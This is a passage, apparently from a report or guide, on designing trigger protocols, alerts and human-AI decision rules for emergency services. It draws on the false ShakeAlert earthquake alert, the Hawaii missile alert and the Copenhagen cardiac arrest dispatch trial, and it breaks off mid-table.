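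Trigger points also shift the use of AI from the emergency to planning before the season, when planners have time to run a fire-spread model hundreds of times and question its results. During a fire, the commander only has to see whether it has crossed the road chosen as the trigger point. A model that is too slow or too opaque to trust in an eighty-minute window may still be good enough to help planners choose that trigger point.

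In forecast-based action, Red Cross societies, United Nations agencies and governments agree beforehand which forecast will release humanitarian funds and what the funds will pay for. In Bangladesh in July 2020, the UN used a two-step trigger in which a longer-range flood forecast started preparations and a forecast a few days before the flood released the aid. The example shows that organisations can commit themselves to act on a forecast even though the flood may not come. However, these agencies had days to act, so the example is weak evidence about decisions that must be made in minutes.

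A protocol for the town might combine both approaches. The one below is invented and untested. Its 2% threshold is based on the assumption that getting ready causes a loss of 0.1 and avoids a loss of 5 by making a later evacuation faster.

| Step | Trigger and evidence required | Action | Who may order it | When it lapses or ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Calibrated forecast of at least 2%, or a confirmed fire within 15 km upwind | Put buses on standby, call in staff, tell care homes to get ready | Duty officer | After three hours unless she renews it |
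| Evacuate early | Forecast of at least 17% while a perfectly reliable report is on its way, and a person has seen the fire | Order everyone out | Sheriff, or the duty officer if the sheriff is out of reach | A forecast counts for one hour; the order stands until the sheriff cancels it |
| Evacuate at the last safe time | Forecast of at least 5% and no better report, or the fire crosses the 6 km line | Order everyone out | Sheriff, duty officer or incident commander | The order stands until the sheriff cancels it |

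The trigger has to be something that two people would interpret the same way, such as "if the fire crosses Mill Road" rather than "if conditions worsen". The evidence requirement reduces the risk of acting on a single faulty source, and it should be lighter for less disruptive steps. A smoke alert from one camera is enough to put buses on standby, but someone should see the fire before the whole town evacuates.

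The evacuation threshold falls from 17% to 5% as the time to get a better report runs out, so the town should wait on a 10% forecast at 15:00 but evacuate on the same forecast at 16:00. The protocol should explain this change, because a duty officer who hasn't seen the reasoning could easily take it for a mistake. The 17% threshold applies only if the better report would be perfectly reliable. If the town's drone is right nine times in ten, the threshold should be 12% instead.

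Pre-delegated authority is permission that the usual decision-maker, such as the sheriff, gives in advance so that others can act without waiting. It works best when it belongs to a post rather than a named person, who may be on leave. Expiry times matter because a forecast made with the 14:00 wind shouldn't be used to justify an order at 17:00. The thresholds themselves should also expire, for instance when the software changes or the town builds a second road out.

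The Washington sirens show what can go wrong when a protocol has a trigger but no effective check on the evidence. The National Weather Service had issued a tsunami warning for part of Alaska but not for Washington. Staff at the state's warning centre saw it and activated the sirens "before fully understanding the warning", a spokesperson told Goldstein-Street. They probably had time to read it. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake* cites the state's modelling of a much larger Alaskan earthquake, in which waves take 3.5 to 4 hours to reach Washington's outer coast. A required check that the warning area included Washington would have taken perhaps a minute.

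Cancellation was also a problem. Some residents complained that the sirens came with no message explaining the situation or telling them when it was safe. A service can write its cancellation message when it writes the warning, and decide then who may send it and on what evidence. The cancellation should go out through every channel that carried the warning.

### The false earthquake alert of 4 December 2025

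Earthquake warnings must go out too quickly for anyone to spend a minute checking them, so the evidence requirement has to be part of the software. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, takes data from nearly 1,700 of its own stations in California, Oregon and Washington. It also uses stations in Nevada, because people across the border can feel Nevada earthquakes (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). At least four sensors, spaced about 20 km apart, must detect what looks like an earthquake before the system sends an alert, according to ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire (FOX 5 DC, 2025, *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*).

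The agencies and companies that deliver the alerts have fixed their thresholds in advance too. The *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026), from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes the current settings. Android phones show an alert for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more if their owners can expect at least weak shaking. Apple's alerts require a magnitude of at least 5.0 and at least light expected shaking. Different thresholds make sense when some responses are more disruptive than others. The same signal can open a fire station's doors, which disrupts almost nothing, or delay aircraft landings, which is much more disruptive.

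On 4 December 2025, shortly after 8:07 a.m., ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 km east of Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025), which the system produced automatically five minutes later, still listed the event. It predicted that strong shaking would follow the message by about 7 seconds in Carson City, 12 in Reno and 15 in South Lake Tahoe. These figures were optimistic about how much warning people would have had. *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance* (Saunders and Wald, 2025) compared such predictions with public surveys and found many reports of shorter warnings, late alerts and missed alerts. If the earthquake had been real and a seismologist had spent half a minute checking the data before the alert went out, the shaking would have reached all three places before the warning.

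The alert went out through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system, the MyShake app and phones' operating systems. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed earthquake, received the instruction to drop, cover and hold on. At least one television station reported the earthquake as news, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*.

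USGS has staff on watch around the clock, but they check an alert only after it has gone out. After the Nevada alert, they examined the data, decided the alert was false and had the event removed from the agency's web pages. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reports that the alert was cancelled several minutes after it went out. SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025) reports that the agency posted its public statement on X at 8:45, more than half an hour after the phones had sounded. Berkeley's seismologists, who developed MyShake, posted their own explanation at 9:55.

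The explanation changed over time. On the day, USGS officials told reporters that at least four stations had detected ground motion, perhaps from something in the field. About a week later, the director of Nevada's seismological laboratory said that a faulty power system at one station had contributed. A Berkeley scientist who works on ShakeAlert told Graff that the system should have discarded the bad data but hadn't. The operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations to prevent a repeat.

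USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), dated 13 January, gives the fullest account. ShakeAlert had misread data from five stations near the state border. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres were malfunctioning. A fourth had a faulty seismometer. The fifth, in a town, picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter. The software's safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient in this case". The agency called its analysis preliminary and said it was changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

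Three of the five false readings therefore had a common cause, which greatly weakens a rule that counts stations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each station gives a false reading in one ten-second interval out of a thousand. If the faults are independent, four particular stations will all be wrong at once about once in 300,000 years. But if a shared communications link makes three of them fail together in one interval out of 100,000, and the fourth still fails independently, all four will be wrong at once and cause a false alert about once in 30 years. Counting all the stations on a shared link as one would address this, though it might delay some real alerts. Faults at single stations are routine. Cal OES reports that about 30% of California's stations need some maintenance each month, from software updates to new cables.

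ShakeAlert had a good record before the false alert. Berkeley counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and officials said the false alert was the first sent without any earthquake, so more than 99% of alerts were for real earthquakes. That figure doesn't account for alerts that reached too many people, which ShakeAlert's operations leader told KQED had happened before. It happened again in June 2026, when a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, triggered phone alerts in northern Nevada, more than 180 miles away (KUNR, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*, 2026).

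Problems with false signals have continued. In March 2026, the USGS's automated detection system listed several earthquakes in northern and central California that hadn't happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8. These were all below the phone thresholds, and SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that no loud phone alarms followed. In *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026) reviewed the system's response to a real magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino. ShakeAlert gave useful warnings, with at most 5 to 55 seconds before potentially damaging shaking, but they too wrote that its handling of spurious triggers should improve.

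The false alert happened because the evidence requirement failed. It doesn't show that automatic sending was a mistake, since taking cover does little harm and there was no time for approval. People did have time to manage the withdrawal. If they had prepared a message in advance, the watch staff could have sent it to the same phones within seconds of deciding that the alert was false. Machines that act on an alert also need a prepared procedure for returning to normal, so that trains don't stay stopped and gas valves don't stay closed while operators search for news.

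### When the event does not fit the plan

A protocol can only cover events that its writers can imagine. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, by Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, describes how Israel's earthquake warning system classified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake on 26 October 2024 and alerted over a million people. The trigger worked as designed, but the design didn't account for this kind of event. Missing a real threat is more dangerous. Burning embers can carry a wildfire over a trigger line without anyone noticing, or the fire can destroy the camera that was supposed to report it. Staff who have learned to wait for the trigger may then keep waiting.

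Experienced commanders also object that a fixed rule doesn't account for what they can see. The firefighters at West, Texas, were following a strong routine when they went into a building that was about to explode. They would also have gone in under a written trigger for "building fire".

A protocol can meet much of this objection by fixing only the first step. When the forecast passes 2%, the buses go on standby without further discussion while the duty officer finds out what kind of fire this is. She and the commander use their judgement for the later steps. The service should have to take the first step once the trigger is met, but no one should have to wait for the trigger before acting. A commander who sees embers landing in the town can order people out even if the forecast is below 2%.

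This works well only if the first step causes little expense or harm and is easy to undo. Officials can send standby buses back, but moving intensive-care patients or shutting down a chemical plant can cause deaths. For steps like those, a trigger should probably require a named person to decide whether to act, rather than start the action automatically. One-way triggers also add false alarms, because each one is another reason to act, and planners should count those false alarms in C.

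Leaving the later steps open also brings back some of the problems that fixed thresholds were meant to solve. People who are allowed to depart from the plan may do so because they have seen something important, or because they are hurried and attached to their first impression. The Washington staff meant well and acted quickly, but a stricter rule would have served them better. Asking for a one-line reason, such as "embers falling on Mill Road", might discourage poorly justified departures while delaying good ones by a few seconds at most. Services could test this in exercises by giving some crews an incident that fits the protocol and others one that doesn't.

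## Alerts and displays that can be read in seconds

At 14:40, while the duty officer is talking to the commander, her phone receives the software's forecast that the fire has a 10% chance of reaching the town. The protocol covers this case, but she still has to find the right row, turn the arrival time into a deadline and remember who may order what. The alert's designer can do most of this work in advance.

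### What an alert has to answer

An alert should start with what the danger is and where, because readers need both to understand the rest. Plain words and place names are quicker to use than codes. If the software has only an approximate location, the alert should show the whole possible area, because a crew that drives to a precise but wrong point loses time.

Alerts and displays must show the calibrated probability of the danger, not the raw score, so that the reader can compare it with the action threshold.

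An alert should give the deadline for deciding as well as the time the danger will arrive, because the arrival time matters mainly for setting that deadline. An officer who reads only the arrival time, "18:00", may think she has more than three hours to decide on an evacuation when she has eighty minutes. A clock time for the deadline is safer than "80 minutes left", which is wrong if she opens the message ten minutes late.

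The alert should also name the action the protocol prescribes and the one person responsible for the decision. When five people receive the same alert, each can easily assume that someone else is dealing with it.

Finally, the alert needs a status. It is pending if nobody has checked it, confirmed if a person or an independent source has, and cancelled if the danger isn't there or has passed. The cancellation has to be as noticeable as the alert. In 2025, a missed cancellation contributed to an armed police response to a false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland.

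Here is an invented alert for the town, before and after a redesign:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Spread event, severity 4 | Wildfire moving towards the town |
| Where? | Grid cell 4417-B | 10 km west, 4 km before Mill Road |
| How likely? | Score 0.83 | 1 in 10 that it reaches the town |
| How soon? | ETA 200 min | Arrival 18:00. Decide on evacuation by 16:00 |
| Which action? | (none) | Standby now: buses, staff, care homes |
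| Who decides? | (none) | You (duty officer). Evacuation: sheriff |
| Status? | Active | Fire confirmed. Forecast unchecked; drone report 15:10 |
| Anything else? | Model version, run number, humidity, fuel index | (one tap away) |

The answers on the new card total fewer than fifty words, so she can read them in perhaps fifteen seconds. The old card is shorter, but she would have to look up the grid cell, the meaning of the score and the protocol. The service can also have the new card hide the probability until she has written down her own forecast.

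The model's version and the weather readings belong in the log, where reviewers will need them. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for leaving them off the card. It reports a survey of 19 physicians at a children's hospital in Washington, D.C. about AI support for treating severe injuries. Seventeen wanted to see the recommended treatment, 15 wanted its probability, and 15 wanted the patient information behind it. Only three wanted to know how the developers had built the model, and only three wanted to know how well it performed. Staff do need to know how well a model performs, but they can learn that in training.

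Some alerts can be even shorter. A cardiac arrest alert can leave out the caller's address because the dispatcher already has it on the screen. An earthquake alert on a phone has room for little more than the danger and the instruction to take cover, and it doesn't need to say who should act because it goes directly to the person who must.

### Summaries and recommendations in trauma care

Listing the prescribed action assumes that people decide better with a recommendation than with well-organised facts alone. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 surgeons, physicians and other trained staff from six American health systems. The evidence comes from hospital medicine, but the participants were experts making urgent decisions with incomplete information.

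Each participant worked through 12 cases based on the records of injured children. In each case, a recorded voice read the ambulance report and then the examination findings, which took about 90 seconds on average. Participants had to decide which treatments the child needed before a countdown ended, 30 seconds after the recording. The researchers analysed two of these decisions, whether to give blood and whether to operate on the brain. They had chosen cases that a statistical model placed near the borderline for one of the two.

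Three cases had no AI support. In three more, a display listed the key findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the other six, this display also showed a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment after the recording ended. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers make exactly nine of each participant's twelve recommendations correct. They told participants only that the system could sometimes be wrong.

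Technical problems spoiled one participant's data, which left 816 decisions. The accuracy figures below come from Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, and the odds ratios come from the paper. An odds ratio above 1 means a correct decision was more likely with AI than without it, after adjusting for factors such as specialty and the difficulty of the decision.

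| Support | Decisions | Correct | Odds ratio against no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 204 | 55.8% | – |
| Summarised information | 204 | 56.3% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendation | 408 | 64.4% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

With the summary alone, participants got about one more decision right in 204 than they did without AI. With the recommendation as well, accuracy rose by almost nine percentage points, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Neither display had a detectable effect on how long people took. However, participants who saw the recommendations would have done better by following every one, since the recommendations were right 75% of the time.

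The difference between the two AI displays was about eight points, but it wasn't statistically significant. The odds ratio was 1.44, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 2.14, which includes 1, or no difference. The p-value was about 0.075 before correction. The researchers made three comparisons, which raised the chance of a false positive, so they applied a standard correction that doubled the p-value to 0.15. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a difference, because only 204 decisions were made with the summary alone, and in 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the participant had moved on before the recommendation appeared.

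Some of the apparent benefit of the recommendations may also come from chance or from easier cases rather than from the advice. The two displays were the same until the end of the recording, yet the answers people settled on during the recording were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time in the summary cases. The 64% leaves out people who corrected themselves after seeing a recommendation, but there were probably too few of them to explain the whole gap.

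Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Participants saw 71 of them and answered correctly in 36 cases, answered incorrectly in 34, and ran out of time in one. In 26 of the 34, they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. In two they switched to a wrong answer afterwards, and in six they gave their first answer only after seeing the recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' accuracy between correct and incorrect recommendations, but with so few wrong ones, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The late timing of the recommendations also protected participants, because most had already formed a view.

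That protection has a drawback. In about half the decisions, people gave their first answer before hearing the physical examination findings. If the software waits for complete information, its advice may come too late to matter, but if it gives advice early, it will be wrong more often. An emergency service could send an early alert marked as pending and update it. It could also list the information the software still lacks, as the redesigned card does with the drone report. Mastrianni and colleagues make a similar suggestion, because their display showed only the findings the team had already collected, and participants tended to regard the summary as objective.

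### What people stop looking at

A language model can explain a situation in ordinary sentences, but people have to look away from something else to read them. Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) measured this with an eye tracker in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*. Thirteen people recruited at Oklahoma State University played a computer game in which they moved through rooms, avoided fire and rescued victims whose health was falling. Each played three rounds of up to 15 minutes, two with a language model and one without. In the rounds with the model, players could press a key to get directions in a chat window and see the victims' health for five seconds.

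With the model, players scored more points and rescued more victims per move, but they didn't rescue significantly more victims in total. They spent less time looking at the game and more looking at the chat window. Attention to the game fell by about 0.07 on the study's scale among players the researchers called experts, compared with 0.18 among the others. These "experts" had done better on two tests of attention and visual search, but they weren't experienced rescuers.

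The study can't show that the model's advice caused the better scores, because the same key press also revealed the victims' health, which was otherwise hidden. The researchers also didn't test what happens when the advice is wrong, which is when looking away from the scene would matter most. The study had only 13 players and used a simple game, so the result is best taken as a reason to measure where commanders look during exercises. Meanwhile, a service can keep text short and put it next to the map or camera image it describes. A radio message may be better than on-screen text for a commander standing near the fire.

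### Showing doubt and giving reasons

Labels such as "medium risk" are a poor way to show uncertainty because readers can interpret them differently. One physician interviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues said that such a label would leave them asking "is it recommended, or is it not?" If the alert shows a number next to the action threshold, such as "10%; evacuate at 5% if no better report by 16:00", the duty officer can see both the uncertainty and what to do about it.

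An alert should include a range only if the range could change the decision. If the forecast is between 7% and 14% and the threshold is 5%, the officer evacuates at the deadline whichever figure in that range is correct. If the forecast is between 3% and 12%, the alert should show the range and what would narrow it, such as the drone's report. For timing, the early end of the range matters most. If the fire could arrive at any time from 17:15 to 19:00, the officer has to decide by 15:15, and a card that shows only the middle of the range would put her deadline almost an hour too late.

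Explanations are harder to justify when time is short. In some of the studies that Mastrianni and colleagues reviewed, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and in others more likely. Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence in a system even when they consider the explanations poor. They may work better on difficult or important tasks, where people have a reason to spend time on them. A dispatcher's task is important enough to give them that reason, but they don't have time to read an explanation with a caller on the line.

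An operator can check a camera frame with a box around the suspected gun in a second or two, and may recognise an umbrella at once. A paragraph about why the software suspects a gun would take longer to read and be harder to verify. When there are minutes or hours to decide, an explanation of what would change the result could be more useful, such as "falls below 5% if the wind turns north". The duty officer can then ask the crew about the wind. The published evidence reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues includes no trial comparing these options in a control room.

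### How many alerts one person can handle

Even a well-designed card fails if it arrives among hundreds of others. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly to alarms, or to ignore them, after too many false or unimportant ones. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have dealt with this problem for decades, and emergency services can use their figures as a starting point.

The best-known guide is Publication 191 from EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) set the guide's recommended limits beside typical rates in industry:

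| | Recommended limit | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms still standing, on average | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |

A limit of 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes, which the industry can meet, though many plants haven't. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals, found that about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation. Another quarter or so averaged one to two, which EEMUA considers manageable.

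ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in these industries, takes a similar approach. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws on both documents to define an alarm flood as a rate too high for the operator to manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. *Alarm management by numbers*, from Emerson, which sells control systems, explains that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the guides, so they aren't fixed limits of human attention.

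One camera running the hypothetical weapon detector would stay within these limits. Three would produce nearly two false alarms in ten minutes, close to the top of the manageable range. The desk with fifty cameras would get thirty in the same time, three times the level that counts as a flood.

Dispatchers may learn to dismiss even infrequent alerts if most of them are false. The cardiac arrest detector described earlier would give a dispatcher who takes a hundred calls in a shift only three or four alerts, well within any limit, but most would be false. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* makes the general point that improving an alarm system takes more than reducing the number of alarms.

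IChemE defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, so an alert should wait silently in a list if the protocol attaches no action to it. A control room can also combine alerts about the same incident, so that six cameras pointing at one column of smoke produce one alert with six images. Raising the detector's alert threshold is the easiest way to reduce the number of alerts, but the detector will then miss more events without anyone at the desk noticing.

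### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

The false missile alert in Hawaii, which involved no AI, is one of the best-documented cases of a poorly designed alerting screen because both the state and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated it.

During a change of shift, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced missile drill by playing a recording over the phone while posing as the US military's Pacific Command. Wiley (2018) told the FCC in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* that the recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill". The incoming supervisor had misunderstood the plan and wasn't in the room.

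*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, describes a drop-down menu in the alerting software that offered "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert". The one warning officer who was logged in chose the second. A prompt then asked whether he was sure he wanted to send "this Alert". It used the same wording for tests and did not show the message again. He clicked yes, and at 8:07 phones across the state displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

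Staff learned of the mistake within about a minute, when their own phones sounded. By 8:10 they had told the governor, Pacific Command and the Honolulu police. The officer who had sent the alert didn't respond when a colleague told him to cancel it, so another colleague took his mouse and canceled it at about 8:12. But the "cancel" command only stopped the system from sending the alert to more phones, and people who had already received it saw no change.

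The agency had no prepared correction. It posted on social media at 8:20, and the governor repeated the post four minutes later. He could not do so sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password. Staff then discussed which official code a correction should carry. They wrongly believed they had to consult the federal emergency agency, FEMA. Once they got through, FEMA agreed with their choice within 45 seconds. The correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

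The menu's role in causing the false alert is uncertain. Oliveira's inquiry listed poor software design among the causes, and the near-identical options made it easy to select the wrong one. But the officer said in a written statement that he had missed the word "exercise" and believed the attack was real. If so, he chose the live alert on purpose, and a clearer menu might not have stopped him. Wiley couldn't judge whether the statement was true, because the officer refused an interview. Requiring a second person's approval would have prevented the alert in either case, as McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, because everyone else in the room knew it was a drill.

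The agency introduced a two-person rule for both tests and real alerts. Oliveira also recommended a confirmation prompt that shows what the officer is about to send, a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". According to Wiley, other agencies commonly require a separate login or program for live alerts, and some software uses colours or watermarks to distinguish tests. Waiting for a second person to approve an alert takes time that matters when a missile is minutes away, but in a staffed control room it need only take a few seconds.

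The correction was slow because the agency was not prepared for a false alert, not because of what the officer believed. None of the 20 steps in the agency's checklist covered a false alert. Its planning staff had already noticed that the agency needed an "all clear" message, but nobody had written one. The agency had practised the checklist 26 times. The drill on the morning of the false alert was due to end after step 7, before the steps for standing down, which began at step 18.

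## When the AI and the human disagree

The duty officer wrote down her own forecast before opening the software's at 14:40. She gave the fire a 25% chance of reaching the town, and the software's forecast is 10%. A drone report is due at 15:10. The protocol calls for evacuating now at 25% and waiting for the drone report at 10%, but it doesn't specify which forecast to use.

This is a divergence, because the two figures call for different actions. At 16:00, with no better report, both would be above the 5% threshold, and she could recommend evacuation without settling which figure was right. It helps to check whether the figures call for different actions before trying to resolve the disagreement.

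### Why two assessments differ

The user and the AI may have different evidence. For example, the commander may have just told the user that the wind is strengthening, while the software is still using the 14:00 weather readings. The user can then enter the new wind speed and run the forecast again.

*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Bergen, Norway, of experimental software on 14 calls in which ambulance operators had missed a stroke. Operators there can't readily see a patient's medical history. The software identified six of the strokes from the transcript alone and nine when it also had hospital records and prescriptions. The researchers warn that 14 calls are too few to estimate how well it works. Still, when an alert depends on the records, showing the operator "previous stroke" would help her more than the alert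 alone.

Averaging the officer's and the software's estimates can be a mistake when they rest on different evidence. Suppose one fire in twenty, or 5%, reaches the town on a day like this. Starting from that 5%, the officer's evidence raises the chance to 25%, and the software's separate evidence raises it to 10%. Because both sets of evidence raise the chance, someone who had both would put it at about 41%, higher than either estimate. This holds only if the two forecasts don't rest on the same wind report.

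People and software can also agree on the probability but use different thresholds for acting on it. Iversen's software flagged a stroke only at 50% or more, a cut-off the researchers hadn't yet tuned, while an operator might reasonably send an ambulance at 20%. If both estimate a 30% chance of stroke, the operator sends an ambulance and the software doesn't flag the call. Resolving this disagreement requires a shared threshold, not more facts about the patient.

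Sometimes the software and the officer disagree because they are assessing different events. The software may count the fire as reaching the town if it touches the municipal boundary within 24 hours, while the officer is thinking of houses burning this evening. The protocol should define the event, the place and the period, and the display should show the same definition.

Finally, the AI's or the officer's assessment may contain an error. Dust may have set off a smoke-detection camera, or the officer may be looking at the wrong road. She then needs to find the faulty reading and correct or discard it. But different probabilities don't prove an error, since 10% and 25% can both be reasonable on different evidence.

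With eighty minutes, the officer can work through these possibilities, starting with the definition and the threshold because they take seconds to check. A dispatcher with a caller on the line usually can't, so she needs a rule for what to do when she has no time to find out why she and the AI disagree.

### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

The best evidence on how dispatchers handle such disagreements comes from the Copenhagen trial mentioned earlier. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The speech software it tested is now dated, but dispatchers still have to choose between the software's assessment and their own.

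The software analyzed the audio of emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a set threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. They could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

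The researchers randomised 5,242 calls. After excluding calls where the patient had not had a cardiac arrest, and others such as repeat calls and calls where someone had already started CPR, they analysed 654 arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when the system showed the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it hid the alert. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, although the software typically raised its alert some 20 seconds earlier. Dispatchers started CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

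The alerts may still have helped. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of seven. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so following every alert could have added only 9.5 points. Dispatchers may also have learned from alerts on earlier calls and applied what they learned when the alert was hidden. Lee and colleagues had "some concerns" about bias in the trial, a milder rating than they gave the other randomised dispatch trial.

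The main comparison also left out the false alarms, so it can't show whether the alerts caused unnecessary responses.

### Should the dispatchers have obeyed?

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, 22 in the group that saw alerts and 32 in the group that didn't. They would also have sent 1,519 extra full responses to patients who weren't in cardiac arrest, about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. The extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%.

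The dispatchers had a fairly good reason to ignore the software, because an alert that an experienced dispatcher disputes is weaker evidence than the average alert. About 18% of all the software's alerts were correct. If the service had acted on the alerts that dispatchers hadn't, only about 54 of the 1,573 resulting changes (3.4%) would have been for real arrests, since dispatchers had already recognised most of the real arrests themselves. Blomberg and colleagues nonetheless suggest more training to improve compliance, although they also want the software to produce fewer false alarms.

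The cost-loss rule should therefore use the 3.4% rather than the 18%. Acting on disputed alerts is worthwhile if recognising one more arrest saves at least 29 times the cost of a full response.

Recognising an arrest doesn't always save the patient. If it saved one patient in twenty (an invented figure), recognising the 54 arrests would save nearly three lives, with about 560 extra responses for each. Acting on every alert would then do more harm than good if more than one in 560 of those responses caused another patient's death by tying up a vehicle. The extra responses come to about three a day in a region of 1.8 million people, so acting on every alert is probably worthwhile while vehicles are free, but much less so when it would mean sending the only available doctor.

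When an alert is disputed, a service could also start with a smaller step than a full response, such as having the dispatcher ask the caller to watch the patient's chest and describe the breathing again. The trial didn't test this, and it would fail when the caller misjudges the breathing.

### Five rules compared

A service can follow the human, follow the AI, act if either raises the alarm, act only if both do, or ask a third assessor. In Copenhagen, dispatchers had a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 99.6% across the 169,049 calls that the software processed, compared with 85.0% and 97.4% for the software. The table below applies these rules to the Copenhagen figures, scaled to 1,000 cardiac arrests among 151,000 calls, which is about fourteen months of calls in the city.

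| Rule | Missed arrests if errors are independent | Missed arrests with the overlap the trial suggests | False alarms if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prevails | 225 | 225 | 600 |
| AI prevails | 150 | 150 | 3,900 |
| Act if either alarms | 34 | 144 | 4,480 |
| Act only if both alarm | 341 | 231 | 16 |
| Ask a third assessor | 103 | 144 to 231 | 33 |

These figures are rough arithmetic, not trial results. The first row is for a dispatcher who ignores the software completely. In the last row, the third assessor is another dispatcher of the same ability, who decides whenever the first dispatcher and the software disagree. In practice, the dispatchers' and the software's false alarms would overlap to some extent. If the software flagged every call that the dispatchers wrongly took for an arrest, acting on either alarm would cause 3,900 false alarms, and requiring both would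 cause 600 instead of 16.

Acting when either the AI or the human raises an alarm misses the fewest arrests but causes the most false alarms. It suits protective actions that take little effort, such as asking another question or putting buses on standby. Requiring both alarms has the opposite effect, so it makes sense mainly where acting wrongly could do serious harm.

Requiring both the dispatcher and the software to raise an alarm is also dangerous if the software stops working. In Copenhagen, overloaded servers kept a quarter of emergency calls from reaching the software. A service that required both alarms would have missed every cardiac arrest in those calls, even when it was obvious to the dispatcher. The display should distinguish "no sign of arrest" from "not analysed", and the dispatcher's alarm should be enough when the software is down.

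### When both miss the same cases

If dispatchers and the software make errors independently, acting when either raises an alarm would catch 96.6% of cardiac arrests. Dispatchers miss 22.5% and the software misses 15%, so both would miss 0.225 × 0.15, or 3.4%.

If this were right, dispatchers would recognise the arrests that the software flagged about as often as any others, or 77.5% of the time. In the trial, dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of them. Out of 1,000 arrests, the software flags 850, and dispatchers recognise about 769 of those. Dispatchers recognise 775 in total, so they catch only about six of the 150 that the software missed. Together, the software and dispatchers catch about 856, or 86%, compared with 85% for the software alone.

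The 86% is approximate because the two populations differ. The 77.5% covers 1,110 arrests, including many that the researchers left out of the trial's main comparison, while the 90.5% covers 336 arrests. If dispatchers recognised 85% of all flagged arrests, the combined figure would be about 90%. Even then, the service would miss nearly three times as many arrests as the independent calculation predicts.

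The likely reason is that the dispatcher's and the software's assessments are both based on the same caller's account, so a misleading account can make both wrong. A second assessor who uses other evidence, such as medical records, video or another witness, can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one who relies on the same call.

### Asking a third assessor

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with four other arrangements in four medical studies. Doctors and other medical staff judged knee scans, heart traces, spine X-rays and short endoscopy videos in online questionnaires. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

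| Who decides | Knee scans | Heart traces | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
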